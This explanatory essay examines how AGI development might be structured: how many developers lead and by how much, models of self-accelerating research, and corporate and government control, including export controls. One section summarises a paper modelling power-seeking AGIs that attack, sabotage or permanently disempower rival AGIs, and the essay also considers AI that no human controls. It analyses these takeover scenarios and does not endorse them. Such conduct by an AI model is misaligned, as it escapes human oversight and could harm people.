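# Planning for AGI when no one knows who will control it or how it will be deployed

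## What is uncertain about the future structure of AGI, and what makes the uncertainty deep?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most economically valuable cognitive work. Companies are trying to build it and governments to prepare for it without knowing how many organisations will have it, how far apart those organisations will be in capability, or who will control them.

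Two possible futures show why this matters for planning. In one, a single company is a year ahead of every other developer and runs its best system in its own data centres. A government that wants to inspect, delay or take over the system has only one company to deal with. The company could spend several months on safety tests and still come first. The main worry is what the company, or a state that seized its systems, might do with power that nobody else has.

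In the other future, twenty organisations in several countries run comparable systems with open weights, meaning that the developers have published the trained parameters and anyone with the hardware can run and change the model. Little would change if one developer agreed to slow down. Users can remove the safeguards, so a government would probably do better to invest in defences against misuse, such as faster vaccine production or quicker repair of software flaws. If a government had prepared only for the single company, much of its work would be useless here.

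Definitions of AGI vary, and the choice of definition affects who counts as a developer. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) defines AGI as AI that can reason across a wide range of domains, and notes that a system can be general without being highly sophisticated. By that standard a small university program may be an AGI project, whereas under the economic definition above only the largest developers are serious candidates.

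### Five dimensions of structure

The structure of the field comes down to five things that could each turn out differently:

- The number of leading developers, meaning organisations at or near the highest capability of the day.
- The size of the lead, in months: how long a follower needs to match what the leader can do now.
- Control. A company, a state or a consortium may decide what the systems do, or no human may.
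- Access. A developer can keep a system for its own staff, sell the use of it as a service, or publish the weights.
- One system or many. AGI could be a single system, or a large population of systems that trade, cooperate and compete with one another.

Most published scenarios vary only one or two of these. *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the research organisation RAND, sorts near-term scenarios by who controls AI development: American companies lead, the US government takes over, Chinese organisations make a surprise breakthrough, or a consortium of governments and industry runs development jointly. It adds that AI might become a geopolitical actor with objectives of its own. Each scenario leaves a good deal open; for example, American companies could lead with one firm far ahead or with ten firms level.

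Even a coarse division gives 216 combinations: one, few or many developers; a short, medium or long lead; four kinds of control; three kinds of access; and one system or many. Some combinations are impossible because the dimensions constrain each other.

Open weights can limit how far ahead a developer gets. If a developer publishes every model six months after finishing it, nobody with adequate hardware can be more than about six months behind. That limit disappears if the developer publishes its older models but keeps the best one for internal use, so the presence of open models does not by itself show that developers have similar capabilities. If one developer is a year ahead of everyone else, it is the only leader, but a sole leader may also be only weeks ahead.

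Who controls AGI and how many projects or systems there are affect each other less predictably. In the takeover scenario of Pavel and colleagues, the US government merges American development into one national effort, and other governments then start their own programmes because they fear being left behind, so the number of projects falls in the United States but rises elsewhere. The number of systems can also differ greatly from the number of projects, since one company can run millions of copies of one model, each with a different task and customer. And if no human controls the systems, the number of organisations that built them may soon stop mattering.

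### From the singleton to the first counts of projects

Early writing on the subject was about the end state. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful machine, or a moral code that everyone follows and enforces.

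A singleton is therefore a much broader concept than a single AGI developer. There would be a singleton if twenty developers operated under one effective world authority, but not if a single company led the field and answered to one of several rival states.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) examines how one project might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. Later writers call a world unipolar if one actor holds decisive AI capability and multipolar if several hold comparable capability.

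*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) was the first count of AGI projects, and it found 45 from public sources. Three years later, Fitzgerald and colleagues found 72, with a presence in 37 countries. Most of the increase came from better searching, since 24 of the 39 newly listed projects had already existed in 2017. The corrected total for 2017 was 70, so Baum had missed 25 projects, more than a third, though nearly all the additions were small. Six of them were active in 2017 but had no public presence, and Fitzgerald and colleagues inferred that a similar number might be invisible in 2020.

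The AGI field in the 2020 list was unlike today's. Thirty projects had about five full-time staff or fewer, and only four had around fifty or more: OpenAI, DeepMind, the Human Brain Project and Blue Brain. Private companies hosted 39 projects and universities hosted 15. Nine projects had identifiable military connections, mostly through funding for basic research. Fitzgerald and colleagues saw no sign of a large government project and expected governments to act mainly as regulators.

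Two of the four largest projects, OpenAI and DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), are among today's leading developers. Both openly aimed to build AGI, used deep learning (the training of large neural networks), and had backers who could pay for very large computers. Facebook, whose CommAI project was also on the list, later built large general models as Meta. No frontier developer came from the two brain-simulation projects, the many small private firms, or the academic cognitive architectures, which are programs such as ACT-R and Soar that model human thought.

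Several of today's prominent developers were missing from the survey's list. Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek did not yet exist. The survey team searched carefully for an AGI project at Alibaba, found none and left the company out. Alibaba now publishes one of the most widely used families of open-weight models. The team classified Google Brain as narrow AI, and Google merged it with DeepMind in 2023.

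This is partly because Fitzgerald and colleagues left projects that worked only on deep learning out of the survey unless they said they were trying to build AGI. There were too many such projects to examine individually, and experts disagreed on whether deep learning could lead to AGI at all. The rule was defensible in 2020, but it made a careful count depend on a theory of how AGI would come about, and so excluded much of the work from which later leaders emerged.

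### From risk to deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which can be measured, from uncertainty, which arises when a situation is too unusual to measure this way. A champagne maker who does not know which bottles will burst, but knows roughly what share will, faces risk and can treat the loss as a regular cost. The structure of AGI is uncertain in Knight's sense because the world will go through this transition once, and there are no earlier cases from which to estimate frequencies.

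Knight's distinction concerns probabilities. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a RAND study of long-term policy, uses a broader definition of deep uncertainty. It applies when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the conceptual models that relate the driving forces to each other, the probability distributions for the key variables, or the value of the alternative outcomes. Because disagreement is enough, a question can be deeply uncertain even if each party is quite sure of its own answer.

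The three items correspond to the parts of the standard formula for a rational choice. The expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ p(*s*) × u(c(*a*, *s*)),

where the sum runs over every possible state of the world *s*. A model supplies c, the consequence of the action in that state; p is the probability of the state; and u is the value of the consequence. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, points out that the formula also presupposes a complete list of actions and states, which decision makers often lack. The 2020 survey had no place for a company founded in 2021.

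Suppose a government is deciding whether to make the leading company hold back its next model for six months of tests. If the company is a year ahead, the delay improves safety by *g*. If twenty developers are level, rivals overtake the company and the delay reduces safety by *l*. If *p* is the probability that the company is a year ahead, the delay is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *l*/(*g* + *l*). That threshold is one third if the loss is half the gain, and two thirds if the loss is twice the gain. To use this rule, the government needs a model of what the delay would do in each case, an estimate of *p*, and a scale on which to compare *g* with *l*.

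### No agreed model

Experts disagree about how one AI project's lead would grow or shrink. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, describes a scenario he traces to Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which one project's AI improves itself so fast that it outpaces the rest of the world. He reports that critics commonly call this very unrealistic. He argues that one project could gain a decisive advantage even if progress is gradual, but describes his case as an argument by analogy with history and, at best, "one argument among many".

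History does not settle the matter, because people interpret the same cases differently. In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's book, one participant offered the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru as proof that a few hundred men with better technology can defeat an empire. Others answered that epidemics and local allies accounted for much of the Spanish success. Kokotajlo, joining years later, replied that an AGI would find local allies too. These informal exchanges carry little weight as history, but they show that the cases only loosely constrain the theory.

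Researchers also disagree about how structure affects danger. Fitzgerald and colleagues describe a game-theoretic model by Armstrong and colleagues (2016) in which the risk of catastrophe rises with the number of competing projects and with how close they are in capability, because each has more reason to skimp on safety. In the model, capability is spread evenly across projects, but in the survey the largest projects had more than 100 times the staff of the smallest. Many also shared people or parent organisations, which the survey team took as a sign that a race might be avoidable. In the example of the six-month delay, a planner who accepts the race model and one who expects cooperation will assign different consequences to the same state of the world.

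### No agreed probabilities

Experts judge how likely different outcomes are, but they have no shared method for doing so. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form. He cited the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international bodies, and presented this conclusion as his own opinion. Someone who gives more weight to the break-up of empires could extrapolate in the other direction.

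Expert consensus can also become outdated quickly. The consensus among the experts Pavel and colleagues consulted in 2023 was that China was highly unlikely to produce a major new advance in AI. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1, just over four months after OpenAI released the first version of o1. R1 followed an American advance, so the experts' judgement about who makes new advances arguably still holds, but a planner who took it to mean that China would stay far behind was poorly prepared.

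### No agreed values

Even if everyone accepted the same model and figures, they would still rank the outcomes differently. Bostrom lists what a good singleton could prevent: arms races, extreme inequality between those who hold a decisive technology and the rest, and a scramble to colonise space that uses up its resources. But he notes that a bad singleton would lack the remedies available when one state among many goes bad, where others may overtake it, people can leave it, and better-run neighbours serve as an example.

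Some of that dispute is factual and depends on how likely a singleton is to go bad. The rest is about whether one would accept a greater chance of war between many powers or of a tyranny with no powers outside it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, fears most that authoritarian states will build superintelligence first. In "The Free World Must Prevail", part of *Situational Awareness*, he argues that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage and that every month of lead matters, for safety as well. A reader who distrusts any single holder of such power would want to prevent that same long lead.

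The disagreement over access is similar. Fitzgerald and colleagues cite the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who favours open-source development because large corporations concentrate wealth and influence government policy in their own favour, and Bostrom, who warns that shared code would make the race closer. Each could accept the other's prediction and keep his own preference. In the example of the six-month delay, they would assign different values to *g* and *l*, and better forecasts of *p* would not resolve that difference.

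## Will there be one leading developer or many?

Whether a six-month delay makes sense depends on how far ahead the leading developer is, and that has changed quickly. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 standard tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models reached first place. They stayed there for a median of about seven weeks, and none stayed for 100 days.

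The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times, which is true of models but not of companies. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and its successor o1 for another 98, so OpenAI stayed in front for more than six months. Epoch also counts any increase in the score, however small. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. Epoch revises its estimates as it adds tests, and a later table puts GPT-5.5 Pro ahead again, by 161.3 to 161.0.

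The same table shows roughly how far apart the companies are. The lag below is the time between the release of a developer's best model and the first release, by anyone, of a model that scored at least as high.

| Developer | Best model to June 2026 | Score | First model at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 161.3 | the same model | none |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 161.0 | GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 1.5 months |
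| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 155.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026) | 0.5 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark (April 2026) | 154.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | 4 months |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max (May 2026) | 153.2 | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 6 months |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 152.7 | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 7 months |

These lags are rough estimates. Epoch's error range for GPT-5.5 Pro is 158 to 170, which is wider than the range of scores in the table. The method also understates the lag of a company that has not released anything recently. Google was two weeks behind in February, but by the end of June it had still not passed a level that its rivals reached nearly five months earlier. The index also covers only models that outsiders can test, so a developer using a much better model internally would not show up as a leader.

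An older measure also shows the gap between developers narrowing. The first version of *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra 2024), a study of the AI market circulated in September 2023, described a single model with a large technological lead. By November 2024, 16 developers had models ranked above the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where users compare two models' answers. OpenAI's best model would beat Google's in only about 55% of comparisons.

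### Why costs favour a few large developers

Training is a fixed cost, the same however many people use the model. A billion-dollar training run costs ten dollars per user for a company with 100 million users, and 100 dollars per user for a company with ten million. Serving one more user costs little by comparison, so the larger company can charge less and still recover its costs. *Concentrating intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2025) raises the possibility of a natural monopoly, a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than two.

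Fierce competition may lead to concentration. According to Korinek and Vipra, many observers thought that the leading developers' prices in 2024 barely covered the cost of running the models. A company with prices that low cannot pay for training out of its sales and has to rely on investors. If investors stop funding them, weaker developers will have to close or sell themselves to stronger ones.

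So far, investors have helped keep the field open. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months its Grok-2 model ranked among the top three on a leaderboard of AI models. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough can enter the field.

Developers can spend money on computing power only if chips and electricity are available. A summary of the study, *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence*, describes the chip designer Nvidia as a near-monopoly supplier of computing power. Nvidia can sell to every developer, so its position does not by itself make one of them dominant. The risk of dominance is greater if a developer and a supplier combine, and Economic Policy's *AI monopolies* reports Korinek and Vipra's concern that the incentives to combine will grow.

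A large stock of chips also quickly loses its value as a barrier to newcomers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, manufacturers add more than twice the existing stock in a year, and a newcomer with enough money could in principle match today's largest owner from new production alone. If growth slowed, for example because power stations or capital ran short, companies that already had chips and electricity contracts would keep them, and newcomers would struggle to get their own.

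Using the most computing power doesn't guarantee first place either. Epoch estimates that xAI used about seven and a half times as much computing to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, yet GPT-5, which came out a month later, scored 150.0 to Grok 4's 147.1. Epoch labels both computing estimates speculative, but they would have to be very wrong for GPT-5 to have used more computing than Grok 4.

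### How followers catch up

A follower can skip many of the failed experiments that a leader had to pay for. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. A rival that learns which experiments worked could save much of that 90%.

Failures also use up people's time. The Decoder reports that the research organisation METR, which evaluates AI systems, studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants' 82 improvements together made training 33 times faster. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that each 1% of extra speed took about 16 hours of work, most of it on ideas that failed.

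Developers that are behind can learn what works from the leader. Sometimes the leader publishes it or releases a product that shows something is possible. People also take knowledge with them when they leave. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, and Musk co-founded OpenAI before founding xAI.

In distillation, a follower trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. This requires access to those outputs, so it can work with a model sold as a service but not with one that the leader keeps to itself. A thief who copies the trained parameters gets the whole model, even if the developer never released it, but may lack the methods, staff and chips to build the next one.

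Followers also gain from the general fall in costs. Cunningham and colleagues use one estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a level of performance that takes $900 million of computing today would take $300 million in a year and $100 million in two, even if chip prices stayed the same. Epoch AI finds that models small enough for a home computer trail the frontier by a year or less, and concludes that companies will struggle to keep an advantage at any fixed level of capability.

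DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, scored 149.7 on Epoch's index in April 2026, almost level with GPT-5 eight and a half months earlier, and used an estimated one-seventh or so of the computing. If the computing needed for a given score falls to a third each year, that explains a reduction of slightly more than half. Copying, faster progress in methods or a mistaken estimate of GPT-5's computing could account for some of the rest. Epoch AI also warns that developers can tune a model to do well on particular tests, in which case the index overstates its ability.

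Diminishing returns to research help followers too. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the leader slows down while its rivals work on easier improvements that others have already found.

### How automation changes the size of a lead

Automated AI research could make a short lead matter much more. Suppose that a follower working on its own trails by *m* months. The leader then automates its research and works *s* times faster than before. The follower automates too, but *m* months later, and by then the leader has made *s* × *m* months of progress at the old pace. If the follower can copy any advance within *c* months, it never falls more than *c* months behind. The gap, in months of progress at the old pace, is therefore

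gap = *s* × min(*m*, *c*).

If the follower trails by six months and automation makes the leader four times faster, the gap without copying is 24 months of progress at the earlier pace. The gap is only eight months if the follower can copy everything within two months. The lead has not grown in calendar time in either case, but the leader gets more done during it.

A fourfold speed-up is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Cunningham and colleagues list self-reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times in a METR survey of technical workers, and of about four times in Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model. Research also needs chips for experiments, which automation does not supply. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If that share stays constant and reflects how much labour contributes, making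 staff four times as productive would make research only about 1.6 times as fast (the cube root of four). The gap without copying would then be about nine and a half months instead of 24.

The model leaves out a lot. It assumes that a follower can copy everything and needs no resources to do so, but a follower may learn a method and still lack the computing power to use it. It also assumes that *s* and *c* are independent. A company whose best model speeds up its own research has a strong reason not to release that model, which prevents rivals from distilling it and makes *c* longer as *s* rises. Finally, *m* has to mean how far behind a follower would be without copying, because a follower that could always copy within two months would not be six months behind.

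The most important assumption is that *s* stays constant. If the leader's speed instead starts at four times the old pace and doubles every three months, the leader makes 36 months of progress in the first six months and 144 in the next six. The gap between the leader and a follower on the same path six months behind then grows from 36 months to 144. If the leader's speed falls from four times the old pace to two, the gap shrinks from 24 months to 12.

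### When research speeds itself up

Cunningham and colleagues work out when progress would accelerate in this way. They start from algorithmic efficiency, *A*, which is higher when a developer needs less computing power to train a model to a given capability. Suppose a developer raises *A* while its staff and chips stay the same. Its next improvements may be harder to find, because it has already used the easy ideas. But it can also train more capable AI, which helps it find them.

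The model expresses both effects as elasticities. An elasticity, written ε, is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. If *Ȧ* is the rate at which *A* improves and *C* is AI capability, the total effect is

*E* = ε(*Ȧ*, *A*) + ε(*Ȧ*, *C*) × ε(*C*, *A*).

The first term measures how past progress affects the search for new ideas. The product measures the effect of better AI, since efficiency raises capability and capability speeds up research. If *E* is above 1, the growth rate rises as *A* rises, and progress accelerates without more people or chips. If *E* is 1, growth is steady and exponential. If *E* is below 1, growth slows.

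As an invented example, if the first term is 0.4, the effect of capability on research is 0.5, and the effect of efficiency on capability is 0.8, then *E* is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, and progress dies out. If AI becomes twice as useful in research, *E* rises to 0.4 + 1.0 × 0.8 = 1.2, and progress becomes self-sustaining.

Full automation of research therefore does not guarantee an intelligence explosion, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring one about. In the model, no explosion happens if ideas become harder to find faster than AI becomes better at finding them. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the first term alone is well below 1.

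Acceleration can also start and then stop. Suppose two processes each account for half the computing used in training, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces that process's computing to zero, the total only halves, and further progress depends on improving the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. A leader that had one would pull away for a while, but its rivals could close the gap when they had the same spurt later.

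The acceleration might also be narrow. AI could become extremely good at tasks with easily checked answers, such as making code run faster, without improving as quickly at medicine, diplomacy or war. A company with such an AI would have a large lead on research benchmarks but a much smaller one in economic or military power.

Another model, from *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), uses a "reproduction number" like the one epidemiologists use for infections. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to more improvement in the next generation of models. A system can pass this threshold before anyone sees progress speed up, and it can also improve rapidly without passing it. One company's fast year therefore does not show that it is about to leave the others behind.

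### Is the feedback strong enough today?

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough calculation with Epoch's index as the measure of capability. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so that growth in effort produces an equal rate of growth in efficiency. From studies of how capability rises with computing power, they infer that a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. On these figures, progress sustains its own acceleration only if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Their estimate of the actual effect since coding agents arrived is about 9%. (Coding agents are AI systems that write and edit programs with little supervision.)

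So the feedback is at about 60% of the required strength, and Cunningham and colleagues say it has been rising. But the threshold is sensitive to the assumed rate of efficiency improvement. They also list an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year when all parts of the process are included. Replacing the threefold figure with tenfold, and changing nothing else, lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% estimate.

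Other evidence suggests a higher threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than threefold, in which case each unit of effort produces less progress than the calculation assumes. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

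In the spring of 2026, METR tested six AI models as researchers by giving them the NanoGPT task, with up to 10,000 dollars to spend. They started from a version that people had already improved many times, and their contributions were small, according to The Decoder. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot in an orchard that picks only the low-hanging fruit. Newer models may do better, and the NanoGPT contest is a much smaller problem than training a frontier model.

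The companies' own use of AI has grown quickly since then. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude now writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company introduced its coding agent. Neither figure measures how much faster research has become, since a researcher can spend heavily on agents while waiting for an experiment to finish.

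The figures show that at least two rivals are automating at the same time. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* claims that all the major American developers have begun to automate large parts of their research. If they pass the threshold within weeks of one another, the lag *m* is small, and several companies may stay close together even if feedback is strong. In the lead model, a fourfold speed-up with a lag of a month and a half gives a gap of six months of progress.

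### Can the leader shut the others out?

A company can be far ahead in research and still be unable to stop its rivals. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein examine this further step in *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper about AGIs that pursue their own goals and seek power. An attack, in their model, is anything that permanently disempowers another AGI that has not prepared a defence. The outcome depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how long a defence takes, and how far the second AGI lags behind the first. The first AGI ends up alone if

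attack time < lag + defence time.

The time an AGI needs to develop these abilities does not affect the result, because the model assumes it is the same for both AGIs. If the lag averages 60 days, an attack takes six days on average and a defence takes three, a single power is almost certain. If the lag averages 15 days and an attack 30, with the defence time unchanged, the probability of a single power is about 0.3%.

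Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hope for several powerful AGIs rather than one, mainly for safety. They argue that if one AGI in ten shares human values, a world with a single AGI has only a one-in-ten chance of getting one that does, whereas a world with many will contain some that take humanity's side. They accept that people might then die in wars between AGIs.

Their simplest model nevertheless points towards a single power. They think attack is probably quicker than defence, at least in cyberwarfare with small investments, and that the lag may well exceed the attack time. In one example, where the lag is months and an attack takes days, the probability of a single power is at least 92%.

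An outcome with several powers is more likely in a more realistic model. An AGI that does not know whether it is first has more reason to defend itself, because a rival might strike while it is preparing its own attack. The number of rivals also matters, because a would-be single power has to defeat all of them. If it had a 92% chance against each and the results were independent, it would have a 66% chance of beating five and a 19% chance of beating 20. Its chances would be higher if the results were linked, as they might be if a method of attack that worked on one developer's computers worked on all of them.

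The time needed to build things also makes several leading developers more likely than one. If training and testing a new model takes four months, a developer with a six-month lead can complete only one and a half generations before its rival reaches the point where it started. Data centres and power stations take even longer to build, however clever their designer is.

Most ways of turning capability into power are slow as well. Elections come years apart, and a company that wanted to buy most of the world's chips would first have to earn or borrow the money. Sabotage is the main exception, because a leader that broke into its rivals' computers could delete their models or quietly corrupt their training. Its success would depend on the rivals' security, which would probably rely on AI only slightly weaker than the leader's own.

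Rivals can also combine. A leader twice as strong as each of four competitors can beat any one of them but is only half as strong as all four together. This is why players of strategy games learn to gang up on whoever is ahead. States have often joined forces against the most powerful state in a similar way, though they communicate less easily than players around a table and want things besides winning.

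### The case for a lasting single lead

Those who expect one developer to stay ahead can accept that its initial lead will be small. If a company's growth depends on what it already has, a head start of a few months becomes a widening absolute gap, as with two savings accounts that have different balances but earn the same interest rate. If research feedback is above the threshold, the leader's growth rate also rises, so its lead grows in relative terms too. The leader can then spend its revenue on more chips, which strengthens its research further. A government could also create a single developer by merging several companies.

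Human organisations usually become harder to manage as they grow, because departments pursue their own interests and information travels slowly. Copies of one AI system might share goals and exchange information very quickly, so an organisation made up of them could keep the advantages of size for longer than any company or empire has. This depends on the copies cooperating, which developers would have to establish.

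Secrecy would help the leader most of all. Rivals cannot distill its best model if it keeps that model internal, and they cannot form a coalition against an advance they don't know about. Kokotajlo's argument that gradual progress can still give one project a decisive advantage applies here, because the leader only needs to stay far enough ahead for long enough to act.

Whether one expects one power or several therefore depends mainly on how long the leader needs to turn its lead into a position that rivals cannot reverse. Call this time *t*, and let *d* be the time a rival needs to defend itself. With the lag from the lead model, the condition of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein becomes

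*t* < min(*m*, *c*) + *d*.

If the follower trails by six months and needs one month to prepare a defence, the leader has seven months to become dominant. If the follower can copy every advance within two months, the leader has three. Copying therefore changes the outcome only if the leader needs between three and seven months. Someone who expects a decisive cyberattack to take days will predict a single power either way, while someone who thinks dominance takes two years of earning, building and campaigning will predict several. Faster research also matters, because a leader with 24 months of extra progress may need less time to become dominant than one with eight.

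## Will companies, governments or international bodies be in control?

The calculations above treat the leader as a single decision-maker. In practice, whoever can direct the leading developer controls its lead, whether that is a founder, a board, a government or several governments together. At the end of 2026, private companies own and run the most capable American models, but the US government has shown that it can take a model off the market by sending a letter.

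### The possible arrangements

Private companies can develop AGI under ordinary law. Their managers decide what to build, whom to sell it to and on what terms, within the limits of contract, liability and competition law. They keep this control as long as investors or customers pay for the work and governments tolerate it.

Under close state direction, a company keeps its owners and staff, but officials make some of the important decisions, such as who may use a model or which tests it must undergo before release. To give such orders, the state needs either legal powers or control over something the company depends on, such as chips or licences. It also needs officials who understand the systems well enough to know what to order.

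A single national project would replace the competing developers, but a US president would probably need authorization from Congress to force them into one. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to take them. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes, which for a leading AI company could mean hundreds of billions of dollars. The government would have the chips and the trained parameters, but researchers could still resign, and those who are foreign nationals might not get security clearance.

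The members of an international consortium must agree on who pays, who votes, where to put the computers and who may use the results. The country that hosts the data centres could seize them, so the members have to trust the host or spread the equipment among several countries.

It is also possible that no human institution will keep effective control. This could happen under any of the other arrangements, without any change in the law.

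### Who controls a private developer?

A person can control a company without owning most of it. Mark Zuckerberg owns a small minority of Meta's shares but has a majority of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. Google's founders hold just over half the votes at its parent company, Alphabet, through a similar arrangement. Both companies are publicly listed, so founders can keep control after a listing, though the company must then publish its accounts and disclose serious risks.

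OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to bind themselves through charters and unusual boards. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. In November 2023, the non-profit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but the staff and Microsoft could make using that power ruinous.

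Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the board. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

The reliability of a company's promise to pause AI development depends on who controls the company. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg could decide alone whether to keep it. At OpenAI or Anthropic, leaders would have to keep it despite pressure from staff and investors who have a great deal of money at stake.

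### What can a government do as a customer?

Governments can influence developers through what they buy. The clearest test so far is Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense over the terms of use for its Claude models. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* gives the company's account. The department began using Claude in March 2025 under a special policy for government users, and in September 2025 it demanded access for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

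On 4 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. This stopped defence contractors from using the company's products in their work for the department. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that the department had violated Anthropic's right to free speech and struck down one of the designations.

The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's other designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk on 25 September, by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority reasoned that because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would block uses the contract allowed. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but found them irrelevant.

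In October, Anthropic asked the court to reconsider. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

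Even after a final victory for the government, Anthropic would still decide what Claude will do. The department can stop buying the model and keep its contractors from using it on defence work. How much pressure that puts on a developer depends on how much of its business involves the military. The pressure would grow if Anthropic is right that the ruling stretches a law about hostile foreign actors to cover every government contractor.

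### What could a government order?

Export controls had a much faster effect. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. The letter covered any transfer of the Mythos and Fable models to a foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). That night Anthropic switched off its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for everyone, Fortune (2026) reported. The company could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time, according to reports cited in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

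The department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert. Existing export powers had worked much like a ban on release, but the order could not make Anthropic train a different model or hand one over. Keeping it in place would have been costly because it also cut off American customers. Export controls come too late for a model whose weights are already public, because nobody can recall the copies. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set by statute.

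Government control would bring more research under security classification. The US government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, so it could classify work done under a government contract more easily than a company's own research. Nuclear weapons are an exception because the Atomic Energy Act makes design information secret no matter who produces it. Congress could pass a similar law for AI. Secrecy on that scale would exclude many foreign researchers and could end the sales that pay for training.

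The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put defence orders ahead of a company's other work, allocate materials and collect information from industry. In a 2023 executive order, President Biden used the last of these powers to make developers report large training runs and safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The government could use the act to get computing power before other customers. It is less clear that the act could force a developer to remove a model's safeguards, because companies generally have to accept priority orders only for things they normally supply. A developer could argue that a model without safeguards is a different product.

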